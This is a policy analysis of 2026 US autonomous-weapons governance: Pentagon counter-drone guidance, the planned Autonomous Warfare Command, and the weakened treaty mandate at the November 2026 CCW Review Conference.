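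The memo also makes it easier to approve a system than to refuse it. An official who rejects a request has to sign an explanation and send it to the task force that leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work. Hegseth's corrected version, dated 5 November, requires officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Drones have repeatedly flown over American bases, so this is a fair response to a real danger, but the reported terms don't require officials to record the risk of approving a weapon too soon.

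The correction also changed the route for legal reviews, which the services now send to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser instead of through a deputy general counsel for the department's new drone office. The Pentagon has not explained the change, which may be purely administrative.

### A new office and a new command

Hegseth created that office by memo in the summer, Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* on 1 July. Its head is called the "direct reporting portfolio manager" for unmanned systems. The office oversees programmes and spending, not decisions to use force. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the office recommends where to invest, coordinates with the armed services and develops faster ways to buy drones, while the services keep most of the money.

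On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). The last new one was Space Command in 2019. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* quotes Hegseth's reason: "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it." According to CSIS, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which replaced Replicator, started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the Pentagon's 2027 request for it was about $54 billion, roughly 240 times as much.

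The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. A team called Project Agincourt, led by Owen West and Max Strasiser, is planning it. In a memo of 30 November, they set a deadline of 7 January 2027 for sending Trump a nominee for commander and a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to start work, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

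Sources disagree about whether a new combatant command needs congressional approval. Vincent writes that it must be authorised by law. According to National Law Review, the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days. It adds that the Senate must confirm the commander, and that the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. West and Strasiser have prepared for Congress not acting, and say that Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" in that case.

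The Senate's defence bill would authorise a similar command, with its own budget and the authority to run operational tests. The bill would also make the Pentagon's testing office responsible for checking autonomous weapons, and it is unclear how the two would divide the work. If the command did most of the testing, an organisation meant to get drones to troops quickly would also be judging whether they were ready.

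West and Strasiser wrote in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which systems the Pentagon buys in large numbers, as quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat would reveal faults that tests miss, but under the 2023 directive, using even a prototype in combat counts as fielding it. An autonomous weapon would therefore need senior review or a waiver before it could produce evidence from combat.

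The armed services are already preparing for the command. Each will set up a component of it, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). The Army plans to speed up fielding of autonomous combat vehicles and "autonomous fires", its term for artillery and missiles, by fiscal year 2028, which begins on 1 October 2027. "Autonomous" may only mean that a vehicle drives itself. If any of these weapons selects its own targets and the Pentagon's 2023 rules still apply by then, it will need senior approval twice, and the yearly reports to Congress should list it.

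## The campaign for a treaty, from 2023 to the November 2026 Review Conference

American diplomats in Geneva were opposing a binding treaty on autonomous weapons while the Pentagon was planning an Autonomous Warfare Command that would use them. The states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) hold a review conference every five years, and campaigners wanted the November 2026 conference to start treaty negotiations. Instead, the states gave themselves two more years to draft an "instrument" and left open whether it would be binding.

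The previous review conference, in December 2021, had ended in a similar way. Human Rights Watch blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing most of the other countries from opening negotiations. The states agreed only to spend ten days in 2022 considering "possible measures". In November 2023 they gave the Group of Governmental Experts the more specific task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging its nature (United Nations, 2025). That condition let opponents of a treaty help write the text without conceding that it would become one.

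### Two bans and limits on the rest

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the others, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants almost the same. In a working paper for the experts' final session, ICRC (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that are "designed or used to target humans directly" or whose effects are unpredictable, and allowing the rest to attack only "military objectives by nature".

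The phrase "by nature" would exclude many targets that are lawful today. Under the law of war, an object can be a military objective because of what it is, where it is, or how people use or intend to use it. A tank is military by nature, while a house can become a target if, for example, soldiers are firing from it. The Red Cross rule would bar autonomous weapons from attacking the house, because the attack's lawfulness depends on what people are doing there at the time. A Phalanx gun could still shoot down missiles, but perhaps could not fire on a civilian speedboat that an enemy had packed with explosives.

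The ban on targeting people also goes beyond existing law, which lets armed forces attack enemy soldiers. It would outlaw a sentry gun that recognises people and fires at them by itself. It probably would not cover a munition that recognises tanks, even though the munition kills their crews, because the ban is limited to targeting people "directly". The hypothetical radar-hunting munition would also fall outside this ban, and an enemy military radar is a military objective by nature.

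It is harder to say whether the munition would be predictable or controllable enough, because the commander knows its error rate but not which object it will hit. Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the experts in its *Statement on Box V* that accountability requires meaningful human control, and that users' "functional understanding" of a weapon is a key part of it. On that view, the commander should at least know why the sensor might mistake a weather station for a radar.

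Georgia Hinds, a Red Cross legal adviser, told the American broadcaster KPBS in *Killer robots* (2026) that letting an algorithm make life-and-death decisions was "a moral red line" and that better technology could not fix it. This argument against weapons that target people does not depend on their error rates, so it will not persuade a government that judges weapons by how many civilians they kill.

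### The American alternative

The United States has offered voluntary measures instead of a treaty. In 2021 it proposed spending two years on a "code of conduct", which Human Rights Watch said received little support. By November 2026 it largely preferred to let each state set its own controls in line with the law of war, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

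American diplomats had given more detail in September, at a meeting to prepare for the conference. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, they asked for a multi-year mandate with more sessions each year and subgroups on specific legal and technical issues. They also suggested that states voluntarily tell one another how they apply the law of war to autonomous weapons, to build confidence and make their practice more transparent.

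In such exchanges, the Pentagon could explain how its officials decide that a level of human judgment is "appropriate", and other armed forces could copy the good parts. But a state can leave out anything embarrassing, and Pentagon officials have refused even to say whether any autonomous weapon has passed senior review. The United States could take part by describing Directive 3000.09, without changing it or promising to keep it.

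Russia took a similar position. Its delegate said human control was important, but states should choose its "specific forms and methods" themselves. He saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war, as the United States had argued in 2018.

### Support in the General Assembly

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, so its votes better show how many governments want new rules. In August 2024 Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding treaty by 2026. That December the Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, according to Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*. The United States therefore did not vote against the resolution, although it resisted binding rules in the CCW.

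In October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution with the support of 163 states. The Red Cross described it as a call "to negotiate an instrument", in a statement quoted in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter* carried a German headline saying that 163 states wanted a ban. The headline overstates the resolution, since an instrument may be non-binding and need not ban anything.

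Counts of states that want binding rules, or are ready to negotiate, are lower:

| Date | States | What they supported | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 40 | New international law to ban and restrict autonomous weapons | Human Rights Watch |
| August 2026 | More than 70 | Negotiations based on the experts' draft | Stop Killer Robots |
| 22 October 2026 | 50 | A strict negotiating mandate | The Guardian |
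| October 2026 | 163 | Negotiation of "an instrument" | Red Cross |
| Middle of the November conference | 98 | A legally binding instrument | Stop Killer Robots |

Support has clearly grown since 2021, although these counts measure different commitments and campaigners compiled several of the counts. But the CCW has 128 parties and acts by consensus. Even if all 98 states were parties (about 77% of the membership), they would still need the other 30 to agree.

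### The experts' report of September 2026

The Group of Governmental Experts adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called the result "monumental". States had no common definition of lethal autonomous weapons in 2022, but they had agreed on a description by the time the report was adopted. The American delegation counted this description and the section on human control and judgment as the two main advances.

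The wording of that section changed several times. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) reproduces a July 2024 draft in which separate sentences stated that "control" was needed to uphold the law and that "human judgement is essential". By December 2025, the Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (2025) used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". "Context-appropriate" is closer to the American "appropriate" than to the campaigners' "meaningful". The American and Turkish delegations used the phrase "control and human judgment" when they described the final text.

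The final phrase included both "judgment" and "control", so each side kept the noun it wanted. Including "control" was a concession by the United States, whose delegates had objected to the word for years. The word order may matter because "human" describes only the judgment, so a lawyer could argue that a weapon's own settings provide the control. The French delegate, however, took the report to mean that humans exercise control over these weapons.

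The phrase's meaning is closer to the American position. In 2025 the chair asked delegations whether people must exercise control while a weapon selects and engages its targets or could do so indirectly, for instance beforehand (his questions are reproduced in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). According to the Italian delegate, the final text recognises judgment and control exercised "directly or indirectly". A commander who studies an area and then launches the radar-hunting munition would probably qualify. A United Nations transcript of the group's last day records Turkey's statement that the phrase sets no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control.

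American and Russian diplomats also spent nearly 15 hours on the final day revising the text behind closed doors. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* relays accounts from the Washington Post and Human Rights Watch of what the final report left out:

- the requirement that autonomous weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way
- a provision on ethical considerations
- a requirement that humans review military targets identified by AI before an attack
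- references to explainability and traceability, which would help investigators find out how a system chose a target and who was responsible
- references to the design and development of the weapons
- references to international law in general, which the report narrowed to the law of war

Some of these deletions are odd, because the Pentagon's AI principles and Directive 3000.09 already impose similar requirements. One possible reason for the deletions is that the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy alone, but not an international commitment. The State Department did not comment to the Post.

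The deleted rule on reviewing targets would have extended the text to decision-support software such as Lavender and Maven. A cursory approval might have satisfied the rule, but it would have established that a person must check a machine's recommendation, and states could later have specified what the check must include. HeadTopics, reposting the German technology site heise, notes that the report leaves out the use of AI to choose targets, as in Gaza.

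The text was narrowed to the law of war, which does not govern ordinary policing. The report therefore offers little guidance on a government that uses an autonomous weapon against its own people outside war.

Supporters of a treaty disagreed about the quality of the remaining text. Austria's delegate said it was "quite below our expectations" and complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on applying human judgment and control. France was more positive because the report kept the approach of prohibiting some weapons and regulating others. According to the chair, the report also kept a requirement that people be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect.

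France listed subjects the experts still had to settle, including legal reviews of modified weapons, technical tests, and limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters. The United States agreed that the experts needed more time on modifications, although its own directive contained a rule on them that it could have proposed.

### Five days in Geneva

When the review conference opened on 16 November, states had very different plans for the next step. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted states to negotiate a treaty within a year. An Irish-led group proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, almost as many as the experts had used in three years, with a draft protocol due by that year's annual meeting. Human Rights Watch (2026), with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, also asked for a one-year mandate. The United States proposed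 five years of discussion on optional guidelines.

Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and its procedural objections forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, as Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports. As a result, the conference never reviewed how states were applying the CCW's existing rules on weapons such as mines and incendiaries.

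The most detailed account of the negotiations comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a newsletter published by Lex International, which supports a treaty. It describes how the proposed mandate weakened over the week:

| Time | Text under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" suggested instead of "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" instead of "protocol" |
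| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

According to Løvold, nobody seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is itself a framework for separate protocols. Treaty supporters then gave up the word "protocol" in stages, hoping to win over Russia and the United States. By 2 a.m. the text no longer required a binding result, but Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Both terms were gone from the text by the time the talks ended, after 4 a.m.

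The final mandate gives the experts two years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided over the conference, called this a "significant achievement". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, used the same words and said the path to a binding treaty was "still open". Some campaigners called the mandate a "nothing burger".

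The mandate goes further than the previous one, which asked only for the elements of an instrument. States now have to elaborate the instrument itself, which seems to mean drafting it. But any party can still block the text, its content or its legal status, and opponents of a treaty lose nothing if the two years run out without agreement.

### Who stopped the negotiations

Accounts differ on how much Russia and the United States are each to blame for the weaker outcome. Cyprus Mail attributes it to Russia's opposition, though it also names the United States and Israel as opponents of binding rules. Campaigners quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) accused both Russia and the United States, but complained mainly of Russian obstruction during the week. Løvold blames both countries and says they got what they wanted.

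Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia deliberately dragged out the talks and acted in bad faith, while the United States looked for a statement that everyone could accept, according to the Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine in *Росія не зняла заперечень*. US officials said that the need for human control of autonomous weapons had come up in meetings between Trump and Xi Jinping at a Pacific summit, but they did not support a binding treaty.

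These accounts are largely consistent. Russia's refusal decided the final wording, and the United States accepted a two-year deadline after asking for five. But because Russia kept objecting, the United States may never have had to say whether it would have blocked the word "negotiate" without Russia. The United States acted cooperatively in November, but two months earlier its diplomats had helped weaken the text that the conference was discussing.

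RBC-Ukraine reports that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also opposed a binding treaty. This is plausible for Turkey, which had said in September that the experts' work should not be a step towards a treaty. It is doubtful for France and Germany, which were among the 50 states that called for a negotiating mandate in October. The German foreign ministry told heise that it was ready to negotiate a binding protocol but might support another mandate that had consensus.

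Germany's preferred ban is much narrower than the campaigners'. It would cover only weapons completely outside human control, and almost no weapons meet that description if it is taken literally.

### Whether existing law is enough

Opponents of a treaty argue that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons. Nobody in Geneva disputed that it applies, and Hinds told KPBS that commanders remain responsible for using force lawfully. Austria replied that without common rules, each country will interpret the law differently. For example, the September report requires human judgment and control, but if Russia is right that states may choose the form these take, one army could review every target while another only sets a search area.

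That is a good argument for clearer rules, but it doesn't show that the rules have to be binding. Detailed guidelines could also define when a search area is too large. Binding rules would make it harder for a government to drop the limit once it became inconvenient.

Existing law does not contain some of what the campaigners want, and on those points they have a simpler answer. The law lets a commander use an autonomous weapon against enemy soldiers if the attack meets the law's other requirements. The campaigners can therefore answer that a state that says existing law is enough is rejecting a ban on such weapons, and should defend them on their merits.

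The opponents are right, however, that a treaty would not prevent much of the harm that makes the campaign urgent. According to the UN, drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan this year, but KPBS reports that people still control these drones remotely. People also chose the school in Minab as a target, and existing law required them to verify it. Stricter enforcement of that law would do more in such cases than a new rule about machines that select their own targets.

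### Verification and rivals who stay out

A treaty would be difficult to verify because the forbidden feature may exist only in software. An inspector can count drones but cannot see from the outside whether an operator must approve each attack, and an update could remove that step overnight. A ban on targeting people would be difficult to verify for the same reason, since a camera system that recognises tanks could probably be retrained to recognise soldiers.

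After an attack, investigators with access to a weapon's logs might be able to establish whether a person had selected the target, so it matters that the references to traceability were lost in September. A country at war is unlikely to hand over those logs, but it is also unlikely to hand over evidence about attacks on civilians, and states have kept the ban on such attacks even though it is hard to enforce. The American plan for voluntary exchanges would be weaker still, because a state that broke the rules would be unlikely to disclose it.

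The objection about rivals is more serious for the United States. If it joined a treaty and Russia did not, American forces might face weapons in battle that they had given up. The size of this disadvantage depends on the rule. A ban on weapons that nobody can control would make little difference, because commanders have little use for them. A ban on weapons that target people might be a much greater disadvantage against an army that used them.

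Campaigners reply that waiting also has military and security drawbacks. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, told KPBS that criminals and armed groups can easily buy or build some autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons. A treaty could reduce the supply through measures such as the December 2025 draft's ban on states making or transferring lethal autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. It would do less to stop people from building drones at home with software from the internet.

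The other route is to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, so that Russia could not veto it. Human Rights Watch suggested this in 2021, pointing to the separate treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. Its senior arms adviser, Bonnie Docherty, said in November 2026 that states can agree a treaty in 15 months. Løvold also thinks supporters must now look elsewhere. South Africa, which wanted a negotiating mandate, had warned in September against taking the issue out of the CCW. India and South Korea also stressed the value of a forum that includes the major military powers.

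A treaty that the United States did not join would not bind the Pentagon, but it could still affect American operations through allies. Italy and Germany host American bases, and both backed negotiations in October. If they joined a treaty that banned certain autonomous weapons, they might refuse to let American forces store those weapons on their territory or fly them across it. Senator Gallego feared that the United States would lose this kind of access after an accident.
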